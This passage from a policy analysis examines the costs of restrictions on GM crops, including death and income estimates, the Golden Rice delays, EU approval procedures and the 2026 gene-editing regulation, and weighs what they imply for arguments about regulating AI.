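Wesseler and colleagues also estimated how many deaths these losses would cause. A one-year delay of the cowpea in Nigeria would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths, and Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting GM maize in 2006. Castro and McLaughlin's claim that delays in Africa may have led to thousands of deaths fits the upper part of these ranges. Wesseler and colleagues inferred the deaths from the extra calories that bigger harvests would have supplied, rather than observing them, and the thirtyfold range for Nigeria shows how imprecise the method is. The true toll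 could also be higher than they estimated, since they ignored the protein in cowpea and any benefit from spraying less.

The Ugandan estimate has a more basic weakness, because it assumes a crop was ready before its field trials were done. Wesseler and colleagues say Uganda could have introduced a banana resistant to black sigatoka, a leaf disease, in 2007 and saved between 500 and 5,500 lives over the following decade. But field trials of that banana only began that year, and they could not find out from experts what had since become of it. A crop entering its first trials may fail for reasons unrelated to regulation. Counting the loss from 2007 also blames regulators for time that plant breeders would have needed anyway.

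Nigerian farmers, by contrast, began planting GM cowpea in June 2021, about four years later than its developers had hoped. Economists disagree about its value. Wesseler and colleagues put the long-run gain to Nigerian farmers and consumers at about $710 million, with two-thirds going to consumers. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, a study of biotechnology in neglected crops, puts it at $336 million, with more than three-quarters going to farmers. For Ghana, the same study gives a central estimate of $19 million and a range from $5.6 million to $125 million. Early reports from Nigerian farmers describe higher yields and less spraying, and measured results may in time replace these forecasts.

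Wesseler and colleagues also calculated how much harm a government would have to fear for a delay to make economic sense. The threshold was about 68% of the crop's benefits, which for Uganda's banana is more than three times the country's annual health budget. A government could reasonably fear a harm that large, but it would need to say what the harm might be.

### The worldwide cost of bans

*National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2023) gives the broadest estimate. It uses harvest records for 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019, and compares yields across crops, countries and years. If cotton yields rise after a country approves GM cotton, the cause might be good weather or a new fertiliser subsidy. Those would also help the country's wheat, which has no GM variety in the data, so Hansen and Wingender measured cotton's gain relative to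 other crops. They then checked whether cotton made the same relative gain in countries that banned GM cotton. Any difference left after both comparisons is probably the effect of GM seed.

Before approval, yields of the affected crops followed the same trend in countries that later approved GM crops and in those that did not, which supports comparing the two groups. Ten years after approval, yields in the approving countries were about 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019. Without bans, they would have added another $69 billion, so the world got only about a third of the possible gain. Without bans, the world would also have grown 28% more maize and 26% more rapeseed, but only 4% more soybean. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most, because it is poor and warm, grows a lot of maize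 and cotton, and depends heavily on farming.

This seems to conflict with *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), in which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that GM technology had not significantly changed how fast American maize, cotton and soybean yields were rising. Hansen and Wingender agree about maize and soybean. They find that only GM cotton yields more in rich countries with cold winters. American farmers already controlled pests well and planted GM maize and soybean to make that control cheaper. In a country like India, by contrast, Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize could raise national yields by 64%.

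That 64% is a projection, because India has never allowed GM maize. Hansen and Wingender had too few approving countries to measure separately how climate and income affect each crop, so they assumed the effect was the same for all four. The predicted gain for maize in poor countries is therefore partly based on results for cotton, which suffers more from pests. Scheitrum and colleagues compared countries in 2020 and found no significant effect on yields. Hansen and Wingender think their method is better because it removes the influence of weather and national policy and does not count countries where GM crops are legal only on paper. That seems right, but the disagreement shows that the result depends on the method.

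The $69 billion is the value of the extra crops at fixed prices, which is not the same as lost income, because maize would become cheaper if the world grew 28% more of it. The figure also leaves out the higher cost of GM seed and the savings on pesticides and labour. Countries that banned cultivation could often still import GM crops, which made up for some of the loss. Farmers also can't get suitable seed as soon as a ban is lifted. In South Africa, which welcomed GM crops, companies needed about nine years to find and multiply suitable maize varieties, as Wesseler and colleagues report.

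Economists who let prices adjust in their models find much smaller effects on consumption. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when farmers gain access to GM seed. Potential maize yields rise by around 40% on average, but crop prices fall by only 1.3%, and consumption of farm products rises by 0.28% worldwide and 0.59% in low-income countries. These results are preliminary and leave out animal feed, a major use of maize and soybean. The paper also hasn't yet modelled actual bans, so it doesn't show how much of the gain the bans prevented. Another team modelled the reverse, a worldwide switch from GM back to conventional maize, soybean and cotton. According to ChemistryViews' *GM Crops Lower Carbon Footprint of Agriculture*, food costs rose by between 0.27% and 2.2%, with poorer countries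 hit hardest.

None of these models includes crops that nobody developed because the rules made them a poor investment. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth argue in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* (2025) that this loss is large. They write that the EU's share of global spending on agricultural research fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2014, and they blame precautionary rules. But they cite an industry page about research on chemical pesticides, so the figure is weak evidence about GM crops. Some loss of this kind is likely, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

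### Emissions from European farming

In Europe, where GM crops would have raised yields only modestly, some researchers have looked instead for environmental harm from the restrictions. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing GM crops would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's farming emissions in 2017. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* explains that emissions would fall because, if Europe grows more food on the same land, other countries need less farmland and clear less forest.

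The estimate assumes that European farmers would have planted GM seed at American rates, and that every extra tonne grown in Europe replaces a tonne grown elsewhere. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank whose researchers made the estimate, concedes that the second assumption probably overstates the benefit. But it argues that the estimate leaves out a larger effect in the other direction, since European approval would have encouraged other countries to plant GM crops too. The assumed yield gains, 9.7% for insect resistance and 6.5% for herbicide tolerance, are also open to doubt, because Hansen and Wingender find no clear gain for maize or rapeseed in rich, cold countries. Those two crops account for 30 of the 33 million tonnes.

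Using data from 145 countries, Huang and You (2024) find in *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions* that GM crops instead raised farming emissions by about 7% in the countries that adopted them. GM seed made farming more profitable, so farmers spread onto poorer land that needed more fertiliser and fuel. Hansen and Wingender could not separate this spread from a trend that began before approval, so Huang and You may be blaming GM seed for growth that would have happened anyway. Europe also has less spare land to plough than Brazil. But because researchers disagree about whether GM crops raise or lower emissions, the 33 million tonnes is a much less certain loss than the income of a Bangladeshi aubergine farmer.

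### Why the same calculation is not yet possible for AI rules

The GM studies support the premise that restrictions were costly. GM seed most helped farmers who had heavy pest damage and few ways to fight it, and many such farmers lived in countries that did not let them plant it. At any plausible adoption rate, these farmers lost something. The size of the loss is far less certain, because every total depends on a guess about what farmers, seed companies and food buyers would have done without the restrictions. The strongest evidence for a cost comes from poor countries, whereas critics of AI regulation mostly direct the argument at Europe and the United States.

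Nobody could yet repeat Hansen and Wingender's study for AI rules. They had more than twenty years of harvests, all measurable in tonnes per hectare, from countries with and without bans. The EU's AI Act is too new to have a comparable record. AI also has no common unit of output, since a tool that reads X-rays and one that screens job applicants produce different things. And most AI rules set requirements for a product instead of banning it, so an economist would have to work out how much use the requirements prevented.

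An economist could still make a forecast for AI like the one Kumar and colleagues made for Indian aubergines, by assuming a benefit per user and a number of users lost to regulation. The result would depend almost entirely on those two assumptions, and AI changes so quickly that last year's benefit per user may be a poor guide to next year's.

Accelerationists might reasonably object that a few crop traits are too narrow a comparison for AI. The Green Revolution, Andreessen's example of technology defeating hunger, may be closer in breadth. *Two blades of grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that delaying it by ten years would have cost the world about $83 trillion in lost income by 2010, roughly a year of global output. If AI's gains are that large, even a short delay could cost far more than all the bans on GM crops. But the delay in the paper was hypothetical, and the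 estimate drew on decades of records showing that the new crops had worked.

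## What delayed Golden Rice

Economists attribute deaths to delays of GM cowpea and maize, but they infer those deaths from smaller harvests. Golden Rice is more directly connected to health because its inventors designed it to prevent a disease. Critics of precaution such as Adam Thierer therefore use it to argue that caution causes deaths as well as financial losses.

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype that also made it in the grain, using genes from daffodils and a bacterium. The prototype contained only about 1.7 micrograms per gram (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017, *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*). Developers later replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize, raising the level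 to as much as 37 micrograms per gram.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lack enough vitamin A. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, which makes common infections such as measles more dangerous.

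### The estimate of 1.4 million life years

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India lost 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years by not growing Golden Rice from 2002. Each is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or a disability such as blindness. A child who dies loses decades, so the estimate represents far fewer than 1.4 million deaths.

An earlier study had found that India lost about 2.3 million life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. In its pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9%. Wesseler and Zilberman added up the savings for all future years, discounted at 3% a year, and got 5.57 million life years if India started in 2002 and 4.14 million if it started ten years later. Their estimate of the loss from the delay is the difference, about 1.42 million life years. Without discounting, it would be 2.04 million.

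The estimate is cautious in assuming the rice would have a low impact and in leaving out stunted growth, but its starting date is much less cautious. Developers had expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, and Wesseler and Zilberman assume India could have begun then. They name GM crop regulation as the main obstacle.

They also tried to measure the strength of the opposition. A government that weighed only the known costs and benefits would have approved the rice at once, they reason, so India's government must have feared some further cost. They call this the "perceived cost" and work out how large it must have been:

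1. They value each life year at $500 and subtract about $20 million for promoting the rice and maintaining the seed. Approval in 2002 is then worth $2.76 billion, less the perceived cost.
2. They assume that a government that waits has roughly a 10% chance each year of learning whether its fears are justified, so it waits ten years on average. They give the fears a 50% chance of proving wrong, in which case the government approves the rice.
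3. With the 3% discount rate written as a continuous rate of 0.02955, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.76 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.02955), or $1.07 billion.
4. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the perceived cost exceeds 2.76 − 1.07, or about $1.7 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year.

Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation uses no evidence about protests, regulators or even an application for approval. They infer the government's fear from the delay and then credit the opposition with causing it. If India had no suitable rice to approve, the calculation would still give $1.7 billion.

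Writers who took up the issue were less careful. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the estimate to blame opponents, and said the rice had been ready to save millions of lives but lacked regulatory approval. Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* said about eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during twelve years of delay, and asked whether anti-GM campaigners were partly responsible. But that figure covers all deaths from the deficiency worldwide. In Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic scenario, the rice would have removed less than a tenth of the deficiency's burden in India.

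### Problems with the plant

India lost those life years to caution only if there was a usable rice to approve. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, traced the breeding work at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. The seeds that arrived there in January 2001 were of a type grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the trait into Asian varieties. The first open-field harvest of Golden Rice anywhere was in 2004. By 2008 IRRI was running confined trials of nine versions, each with the new genes at a different place in the plant's DNA. From 2011 to 2013 it tested the most promising one with PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice institute.

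In 2016 the best Golden Rice lines still yielded less than the same varieties without the added genes, and Stone and Glover concluded that the new strains "simply are not ready". They call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". Both are sceptics who see Golden Rice partly as a public relations project for the GM industry. But IRRI, which wanted to release the rice, also acknowledged in 2017 that it still had to develop suitable Asian varieties, win approval and show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

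Bollinedi and colleagues found a fault in GR2-R1, the version IRRI had chosen for its later trials. The laboratory method inserts new genes at a random place, and in GR2-R1 they landed inside a gene that helps move a growth hormone around the plant. The team, mostly public-sector breeders in Delhi, had crossed this version into Swarna, a popular Indian rice. Plants with two copies of the insertion grew to 47 centimetres and yielded 8.3 grams of grain, compared with 91 centimetres and 23.2 grams for sister plants without it. Plants with one copy grew almost normally, but farmers need plants with two, because only those breed true.

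The measurements come from ten plants of each kind in a screened enclosure, so the loss could be smaller in a field or in another variety. But further crossing could not repair the damage, because every plant that inherited the new genes also inherited the broken gene. Bollinedi and colleagues judged the lines unfit for commercial growing.

Breeders switched to another version, GR2E. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* (Swamy, Marundan et al., 2021) describes the new lines IRRI developed with PhilRice and Bangladeshi breeders. *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice* (Biswas, Swamy et al., 2021) reports field trials of GR2E in a variety grown on about 26% of Bangladesh's irrigated dry-season rice land. The fault in GR2-R1 therefore explains part of the delay before 2021, but none of the delay since.

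### Regulation and protest

In *Golden rice* (2019), the science writer Ed Regis blames the delay on both regulation and sabotage by activists. He blames regulation more, according to *'Oppressively burdensome' Gov't Regulations Impede Longed-for Approval of Golden Rice*, a summary by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. Regis attributes the rules to irrational fear, poor understanding of the science and extreme adherence to the precautionary principle in the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on trade in living GM organisms. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, has estimated that complying with regulations delayed it by up to ten years.

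Regulation and protest are hard to separate as causes of the delay because campaigners helped shape the rules. Human Progress' *GM Crops Like Golden Rice Will Save Countless Children* quotes Potrykus as saying that once Greenpeace had made the rules extremely precautionary, "they didn't have to do much more".

The rules created work. Wesseler and Zilberman note that regulators preferred developers to remove the antibiotic-resistance genes used in making the plants, which takes substantial time, although a large literature had found those genes harmless. Most of the time regulation takes goes into gathering evidence rather than waiting for officials to read it. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a seminar that year at which a Philippine official said that a standard review takes 35 to 40 working days, and another speaker put the whole safety assessment of a GM crop at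 10 to 14 years.

Potrykus's estimate can't be added to the breeding delay, because much of the work went on at the same time. If collecting safety data takes eight years and breeding a good plant takes ten, abolishing the safety rules saves no time unless they were also slowing the breeding. They may have been, because breeders learn how a plant yields by growing it in many places, and rules on confined trials limit where they can grow it. But neither Regis nor Stone and Glover measure how many years this added.

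### Other ways to reduce vitamin A deficiency

Vitamin A deficiency among Filipino children fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008, without Golden Rice. Stone and Glover credit food supplements, nutrition education and a 2000 law requiring producers to add vitamin A to common ingredients. IRRI accepted that these programmes worked, but suggested they might miss children in hard-to-reach places. Golden Rice could still have helped the children who were deficient in 2008, but there were far fewer of them than in 2003.

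India may be different. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that supplements and fortified foods had been available there for years without solving the problem. The earlier research they cite put the cost of Golden Rice at $3.10 to $19.40 per life year saved, much less than the alternatives. But they hold India's burden constant for the whole decade, so if other programmes reduced it, the rice would have saved fewer life years than they calculated.

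The children at risk also had to eat the rice. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) points out that many of their families do not grow rice or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the trait. These families could get Golden Rice only if commercial farmers grew it and shops sold it at an affordable price.

The evidence that the rice would work in malnourished children was also thin. Wesseler and Zilberman relied on a feeding study that found half a cup a day could supply about 60% of a child's recommended vitamin A. The journal retracted the study in 2015 over breaches of ethical procedure, which does not make its measurements wrong. But Stone and Glover note that the children in the study ate balanced meals with plenty of fat, which the body needs to absorb the vitamin. Poor children often eat little fat, and many have intestinal parasites that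 hinder absorption.

### The Philippine permit and the court ban

The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial propagation in July 2021, and farmers in Antique province were growing it in a pilot project by February 2023. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for insect-resistant aubergine. The petitioners, led by Greenpeace Southeast Asia and the farmers' and scientists' network MASIPAG, had sought a writ of kalikasan, a court order protecting the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

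Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court acted because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The phrase is close to the wording of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but the court treated uncertainty as a reason to stop a crop that the regulator had already approved. That is much closer to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle.

The order also covered field testing, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. That made the ruling harder to satisfy, because PhilRice could no longer run trials that might reduce the uncertainty. But the judges gave the government some way to proceed by ordering agencies to submit stronger risk assessment procedures, according to GMA News' *CA halts release of modified rice, eggplant*.

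In August 2024 the court narrowed its decision to the two crops but kept the ban on both. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, and the case was still under review in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report covered by Manila Bulletin (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings on the crops but gives no date or outcome, so it is weak evidence that the court has decided the appeal.

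Philippine regulators have meanwhile continued to approve GM crops. In April 2026 they cleared another GM rice from IRRI and PhilRice, with extra iron and zinc meant to reduce anaemia and stunting. MASIPAG called for its suspension in June, arguing that poverty and low wages cause malnutrition and that a new seed would not fix either.

### How much of the delay precaution caused

The different explanations cover different years:

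| Years | State of the rice | Likely main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | Early versions with little beta-carotene | Unfinished science |
| 2005–2016 | More beta-carotene, but lower yields in Asian varieties | Breeding problems, perhaps made worse by trial rules |
| 2017–2021 | GR2E bred into Asian varieties and tested | Breeding, safety testing and approval together |
| 2021–April 2024 | Approved in the Philippines, with pilot planting | Early stage of release |
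| Since April 2024 | Banned again in the Philippines | The court's use of precaution |

The Philippine ban, now more than two and a half years old, is the clearest case against precaution. Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate of 1.4 million life years lost covers an earlier decade, when breeders had no Golden Rice that Indian farmers would have wanted to plant. Regulators and protesters therefore can't fairly be blamed for most of that loss.

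Regulation might account for some of the delay. If it added three years, the loss at Wesseler and Zilberman's rate would be about 600,000 life years before discounting, provided the rice reached the children and worked as expected. That would be a terrible loss to accept to guard against a harm nobody had demonstrated. But the three years are only an illustration, and the estimate of "up to ten" comes from Potrykus, an inventor of the rice with a strong interest in the answer.

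Even if the breeding had gone well, India might have refused Golden Rice, as it refused insect-resistant aubergine in 2010. Faulty breeding can explain why the rice was late, but it doesn't show that the rules were harmless.

People who claim that slowing AI causes deaths should count only from when a system was ready for use. Suppose an AI system detects cancers in a laboratory test, and hospitals begin using it five years later. If its developer spent three of those years making it work on different scanners, a safety rule caused at most two years of the delay. Blaming regulation for every death over the five years would repeat the mistake of treating Golden Rice as ready in 2002.

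The claim is stronger for an AI product that already works and is used by patients in other countries. A government that bans such a product can't blame the delay on unfinished engineering, and doctors can measure the benefit rather than forecast it. If the ban also stopped hospitals from testing the product, as the Philippine court stopped field trials, the developer would have little chance of producing the evidence needed to lift the ban.

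## How European GM rules arose and blocked crops

Faulty breeding explains much of the delay to Golden Rice. In Europe, regulators held up crops that companies had already finished developing, so the rules' share of the delay is easier to see.

One of these crops was Amflora, a potato from the German chemical company BASF that made starch for paper and glue. Its developers applied to the Swedish authorities on 5 August 1996, and the EU approved it in 2010. Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive* (2017) reports that BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move its plant science division to the United States, partly because of this 13-year wait. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the European Commission had not followed the voting procedure.

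### The route to approval

Amflora needed approval because of how scientists had made it. A GM crop goes through these steps:

1. The developer sends a safety dossier to the authorities of one member state and names the uses it wants: cultivation, food and feed, or import and processing. Only cultivation requires field trials inside the EU.
2. The national authority passes the dossier to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an independent scientific body that began work in 2002. EFSA identifies possible hazards, judges how serious they are, estimates exposure to them and gives an opinion on the overall risk.
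3. If the opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision to approve the crop, and representatives of the member states vote on it.
4. If they neither approve nor reject it, more senior representatives vote in an appeal committee. Before the EU's Lisbon Treaty, this second vote took place in the Council, where national ministers meet.
5. If the second vote also settles nothing, the Commission may approve the crop itself.

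Approval by vote requires a qualified majority, which is well above half of all votes, and larger countries have more votes. In the years before July 2013, it took 255 of 345 votes. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against.

*Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Smart, 2022) includes a study of these votes from December 2003 to early 2015. Governments reached a qualified majority in one of 61 first-round votes and in none of 57 second-round votes. The last step, which looks like a fallback, became the normal way for GM crops to get approved.

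The crop made little difference to how governments voted. Smart and two colleagues built a statistical model that predicted second-round votes from the country alone, then added the type of crop, its GM trait, its intended use, the developer's home region and the year. A standard measure of the model's fit rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. This suggests that governments were voting on GM crops in general. But EFSA had already given all these crops a favourable opinion, so the data can't show how governments would have treated a crop that EFSA thought dangerous.

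### Where the time went

Smart, Blum and Wesseler timed each step of the approval process in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States and the European Union*, a 2017 paper that Smart reprints. The averages below cover slightly different sets of crops, so the steps do not add up exactly to the totals.

| System and period | Step | Average days |
|---|---|---|
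| EU, 1996–2015 | National authority | 263 |
| | Scientific risk assessment | 929 |
| | Votes and Commission decision | 594 |
| | Whole process | 1,763 |
| United States, 1998–2015 | Field trials | 1,614 |
| | Government review | 889 |
| | Whole process | 2,467 |

In the EU, the scientific assessment took about half of the approval time and the political step about a third. The political step got shorter over the years, while the scientific one tended to get longer. Companies caused some of the scientific delay, because the measured time included periods when EFSA was waiting for them to send more information.

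The Amflora potato took nearly three times as long as average to be approved, and the general halt on approvals accounts for more than five years of that. The political step also took about 977 days longer for potatoes than for maize, but the data included only two potatoes.

The American total is almost two years longer than the European one, but Smart and colleagues warn against concluding that the American system is slower. They start the American count when a developer first asks to run a field trial, and the European count when a developer submits its application. In addition, nearly all the European applications were for import, so developers could rely on trials they had already run abroad.

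A fairer comparison covers only the officials' review of safety evidence, for 26 crops that went through both systems. This review took 686 days in the United States and 995 in the EU, even though all 26 crops already had American approval when they reached Europe. The EU's political step took additional time.

American approvals had also slowed. For crops that entered field trials before 1998, the government review averaged 210 days, less than a quarter of the later average. Smart and colleagues note that the science had not changed, and suggest that reviews slowed because officials became more cautious after several public controversies, the agency was short of staff, and it had to answer more public comments.

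A gap of 309 days is far too small to explain why European farmers grow almost no GM crops. A seed company can plan for ten extra months much more easily than for a vote that governments never settle or national bans that may follow an approval.

### Imports without cultivation

By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but had only one approved for cultivation, according to Smart. European livestock farmers depend on imported protein, above all soy, and the main exporting countries grow GM soy. When governments deadlocked on an import, the Commission could approve it, and the feed kept arriving. Importers still had trouble because exporting countries often approved a new crop before the EU did, and traces of it in a shipment could exceed the EU's strict limits on unapproved crops.

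Cultivation was different because companies mostly stopped applying for permission to grow crops. Only two applications in the data on approval times were for cultivation. Governments were less willing to support cultivation in first-round votes, and several had banned crops that the EU had already approved. Companies had little reason to pay for European field trials when their prospects of selling seed were so poor.

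In 2015 the EU gave member states a legal right to opt out by restricting or banning an approved crop on their own territory. This was meant to let governments opposed to GM crops stop blocking them for everyone else. Smart and two colleagues doubted it would work, because at least two of France, Germany and Italy would have had to start voting in favour of the use they found most sensitive.

European animals therefore eat GM crops that European farmers cannot plant. This can be consistent, since a growing crop can spread pollen or harm insects in ways that a shipment of animal feed can't. But it means the restrictions fell mainly on European farmers and seed developers, and protected consumers from much less than people might assume.

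### What approval costs, and who can afford it

CropLife International, a trade association of pesticide and seed companies, commissioned the two best-known estimates of approval costs. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new GM crop to market at $136 million. About $35 million of that went to regulation, roughly half for safety studies and half for registration and legal work. In 2022 another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, put the total at $115 million and the regulatory part at about $43 million. Both estimates cover approvals in several markets, so European rules account for only part of the cost.

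The industry benefits if people believe regulation is expensive, and other estimates are lower. Smart also cites a 2007 study by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues that put the cost of compliance at $7.1 million to $15.4 million for an insect-resistant maize, and slightly less for a herbicide-tolerant one. The top of that range is close to Phillips McDougall's figure for safety studies alone, so the estimates may differ partly because they count different things as regulation.

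Even at the lower estimates, approval costs favour large companies, because a dossier costs the same however much seed the company sells. Suppose approval costs $35 million and a new trait earns its owner $5 per hectare each year. On 10 million hectares of maize, the company recovers the cost in less than a year. On 100,000 hectares of a vegetable, it would need 70 years. A small company can't afford to get the vegetable approved, and a large one would rather spend its money on maize.

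Delay also makes a new crop less valuable to its developer. A company that discounts future income at 8% a year values $100 million due in five years at about $68 million today. If it has to wait 13 years, as with Amflora, the same income is worth only about $37 million. A large company can rely on income from its other products while it waits, but a start-up with one crop will probably run out of money.

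The applications fit this reasoning. Maize, soy and cotton made up 84% of the European applications in the data, and 72% included herbicide tolerance. Many campaigners opposed GM crops because they feared corporate control of seed, but the rules they supported made it harder for anyone except large corporations to sell GM crops. The rules probably strengthened large companies' hold on the market rather than creating it. Three companies already held about half of the GM seed market by around the end of the 1990s, before the 2001 directive, and patents and takeovers also helped them grow.

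### Why the rules lasted

Approving a GM crop under EU law was hard, and changing the law was just as hard, because both required broad agreement among governments whose positions hardly moved. Between 2007 and mid-2013, France and Poland each withheld support in 35 of 36 first-round votes, and Italy in 32. Smart cites research by Mühlböck and Tosun that links governments' positions in the Council to public fear of GM products, the importance of farming and organic farming in the country, and the voting minister's party. These factors change little when a new safety study comes out.

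Feed imports probably also helped the rules survive, because livestock farmers would have been a powerful lobby for reform if their feed had stopped arriving. Companies that moved their research abroad, as BASF did, had less reason to keep fighting over European law.

Public fear may have faded long before the rules changed. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) cites a Commission survey in which very few consumers were afraid of GM products, and suggests this is because Europeans hardly ever come across them. If so, consumers also had no experience of benefits that would make them demand GM food.

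Some early supporters of strict rules had expected them to be temporary. In 1992 the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote to the Commission that once regulators had gained experience, faster procedures could follow for products that turned out not to need a long assessment. Verfassungsblog argues that this happened in June 2026, 34 years later. It also notes that the Commission never met its duty to report on how the 2001 directive was working. Reporting would have given governments a regular occasion to ask whether they still needed the law, though it would not have forced them to change it.

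### The 2026 regulation

Gene editing led the EU to reconsider its GM law. Editing tools can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign genes behind. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these newer methods still came under the GM law. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit them, partly because laboratories often can't tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*.

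The European Union regulation of 17 June 2026 divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. Category 1 is for plants exempt from the GM rules because they could have arisen without these techniques. To qualify, a plant has to stay within these limits:

- Each edit may insert or replace no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but may delete any number.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three of these edits.
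- Breeders may add longer sequences from plants that could cross with the crop, as long as they do not interrupt an existing gene. An interruption is allowed if the resulting sequence already occurs in those plants.
- The plant may have no more than 20 changes in total for each copy of its genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so it could have up to 120.

The developer asks the authorities to confirm that the plant qualifies, instead of going through a safety assessment. If nobody objects, the developer of a plant meant for field trials should get an answer in about 11 weeks. Sellers must label the seed as NGT, but food made from the plant needs no such label. Organic farmers may not use these plants, and member states have no special right to ban their cultivation.

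Every other NGT plant falls into category 2 and still needs authorisation, although EFSA can ask for less evidence where the changes are simple. National opt-outs remain available for these plants. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides are always in category 2 because their use can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying. According to the regulation, this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance will fall outside the GM law. The EU is therefore moving away from its process-based approach but has kept part of it.

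How long the EU took to correct its mistake depends on when the mistake began. The EU adopted the regulation 25 years after the 2001 directive, and it will apply 27 years after the directive. For edited plants, it may be fairer to count from the 2018 court ruling, which makes it eight years to adoption and ten to application. The EU has not changed course on crops with genes from species they could not cross with. According to the regulation, there is "no indication" that the rules for these crops need adapting at present.

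Supporters of biotechnology therefore think the reform does not go far enough. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) welcomes it but argues that regulators should treat every GM crop like a conventionally bred one, because none of the techniques brings new kinds of risk. Verfassungsblog argues that the numerical limits have little scientific basis and may not leave enough room to attract investment.

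Campaigners think the regulation loosens the rules too much. GMWatch, a group opposed to GM crops, complains in *Review 606* that it removes risk assessment, traceability and food labels for most edited plants. The review quotes ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian seed-saving association, which says the change "opens the floodgates to a wave of patents". Save Our Seeds' *Pause. Slow down. Think it through* (2026) links to news that a coalition filed a lawsuit against the deregulation in September.

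The complaint about patents is serious. Cheaper approval should let small breeders back into the market, but they gain little if large companies hold patents on the traits they need. The regulation requires developers to disclose the patents on category 1 plants and the Commission to study how patents affect breeders, farmers and competition. If the Commission finds serious problems, it is supposed to propose new safeguards where appropriate. These measures are much weaker than the patent ban the European Parliament wanted.

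Labelling is harder to resolve. When researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on NGTs in 2024, labelling divided its members more than any other issue. They eventually agreed that ingredient lists should show NGTs separately from older GM products. But if a laboratory can't detect an edit, inspectors have to rely on paperwork, which some countries do not require. In Britain, which has its own rules for edited plants, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully by removing mandatory labelling and traceability, according to GMWatch.

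### Campaigners and the mad cow crisis

People disagree about what produced Europe's strict GM rules. Critics of precaution usually blame campaigners and a legal principle that let governments act on fears without evidence. Others blame weak early oversight and a loss of trust after the mad cow crisis. If campaigners were to blame, governments should resist early alarm about AI, but if people had lost trust in regulators, governments should set up credible AI rules before a crisis.

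European opinion quickly turned against GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Campaigners used this shift to press supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other large retailers and food manufacturers followed by spring 1999. Activists also destroyed field trials, which made new ones more expensive. Trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the halt on approvals must also have discouraged companies from running them.

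The campaigners against GM crops won with small, well-timed protests and allies in government, including Green parties, even though Monsanto, then the best-known GM seed company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Some activists who want a pause in AI development now study the campaigners' methods.

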